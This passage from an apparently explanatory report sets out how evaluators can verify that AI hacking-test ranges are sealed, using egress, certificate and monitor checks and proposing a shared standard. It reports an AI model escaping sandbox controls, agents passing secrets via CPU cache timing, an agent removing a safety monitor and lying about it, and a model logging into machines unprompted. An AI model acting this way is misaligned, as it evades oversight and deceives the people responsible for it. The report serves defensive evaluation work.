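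For the address tests, the script shouldn't rely on an ordinary download tool, which may send everything to a configured proxy. If it does, a failed download shows only that the proxy is closed. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions*, reports that after its sandbox's proxy failed, an internal OpenAI model built its own network packets and probed Amazon's cloud services for a way out. The script should also make direct connections and try the cloud provider's internal addresses. To confirm that the outside server works, the operators need a connection that supports IPv6, which many office networks don't.

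The operators should also run the name and address tests from the package server's command line, since the server may have a route that the sandbox lacks.

The certificate test uses three temporary servers. The first has a normal exercise certificate, which every program should accept. The second has a real public certificate for the evaluator's own domain, which the exercise's name server points to that server inside the range. A program that accepts this certificate still trusts a public root. The third has a certificate that the exercise's authority signed for a name outside `corp.test`, and a program that accepts it is ignoring the name constraints. The script should try all three connections with each program the exercise uses. It should also compare every trust store with the expected list, since one public certificate tests only the root it leads back to. The operators then delete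 the temporary servers and the script, which would otherwise give the model a working public certificate and the evaluator's name.

The script's results and the outside server's records will sometimes disagree. If the script reports a timeout but the server recorded a contact, the request got out and only the reply was lost, which is enough for a model to send data out. If the script reports success but the server recorded nothing, either a machine in the range imitated the server or the record is faulty. The model should not be started in either case.

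The operators should also test the procedure on a deliberately opened duplicate of the range. Every outside record that should be empty for the real range should show a contact from the duplicate. If one doesn't, the script or the recording has a fault. Finally, a dummy program in the real range should attempt one forbidden connection. The alarm must sound, and the halt must end the run within its time limit. Such a rehearsal could have shown before September that OpenAI's automatic stop didn't work.

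### Where a passed check can mislead

According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's agents exchanged test secrets between sandboxes without any network traffic. One agent changed what was in the processor's cache, a small fast memory that virtual machines on the same computer share, while another timed how long its own data took to load. Agents also used the timing of shared storage, competition for processor time, and a cache of TLS certificates in the offline copy of the web. In most of these tests, OpenAI pointed the agents to the channel or gave them a method. Most of the channels are slow, and they are a smaller danger than a shared package server, but the neighbouring-run test in the table wouldn't detect them. Putting high-risk runs on separate computers removes the channels that depend on shared hardware. Signing all of an exercise's certificates beforehand, with a separate authority for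 each run, should avoid the shared certificate cache.

Repeating the check during a run still leaves gaps. If the script runs every hour and someone accidentally opens a path for ten minutes, the chance that a check catches it is 1 in 6. Checking every ten minutes would catch it, but a script on the model's own machine gives the model a chance to alter the result or learn the outside server's address. Repeating the tests from an idle sandbox with the same settings is safer, and a gateway that records every outbound attempt covers the time between tests.

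Those records and alarms also need protection from the agents. In October, OpenAI disclosed that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor during internal coding work and then lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*. The agent was doing ordinary work, so the case doesn't show how often models do this in hacking tests, but evaluators can't assume that a monitor installed before a run is still operating at the end. The agent shouldn't have access to any account that can change the monitor, and the harness should pause the run if the monitor stops reporting, just as Control Room refuses requests when it fails.

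An intact monitor can still misclassify a model's actions. OpenAI used a new monitor to replay a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved during internal use. The monitor caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those it missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model found that a resource had disappeared and began logging in to other machines without a good reason. That may do little harm inside a company, but two of the attacks in Irregular's exercises began with a missing target followed by exploration, so evaluators should set a lower threshold for stopping a run in a hacking test.

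### Work on a shared standard

Anthropic's requirements cover only organisations that test its models. Irregular runs exercises for several laboratories, and the faulty setup affected models from at least three of them. One customer's rule therefore protects the public only during that customer's tests, unless the evaluator applies it to all its customers.

In August, Irregular promised an open white paper on how to run hacking evaluations securely. It said the paper would discuss standards for internet access and propose protocols and research for stronger models that existing safeguards may not contain. OpenAI said it would take part and planned to bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other laboratories to strengthen common practices. In October, US agencies issued broader voluntary guidance on incidents with AI agents in general.

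OpenAI has also published initial guidelines for safety cases in frontier training and a set of priorities for outside assessments, both listed in its *Safety Systems*. The safety-case guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents. They are most relevant to a laboratory's own training and less so to evaluators, whose main difficulty is that two companies share responsibility for one network.

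Irregular intends to document each challenge's setup, assumptions and parameters with its customers, which addresses the misunderstanding behind its open exercises. A written agreement isn't enough if the network differs from it. A useful standard would require the evaluator to send the customer the pre-run check results and let the customer supply the outside server that records any contact. The customer could then see whether the range was closed before allowing its model to start.
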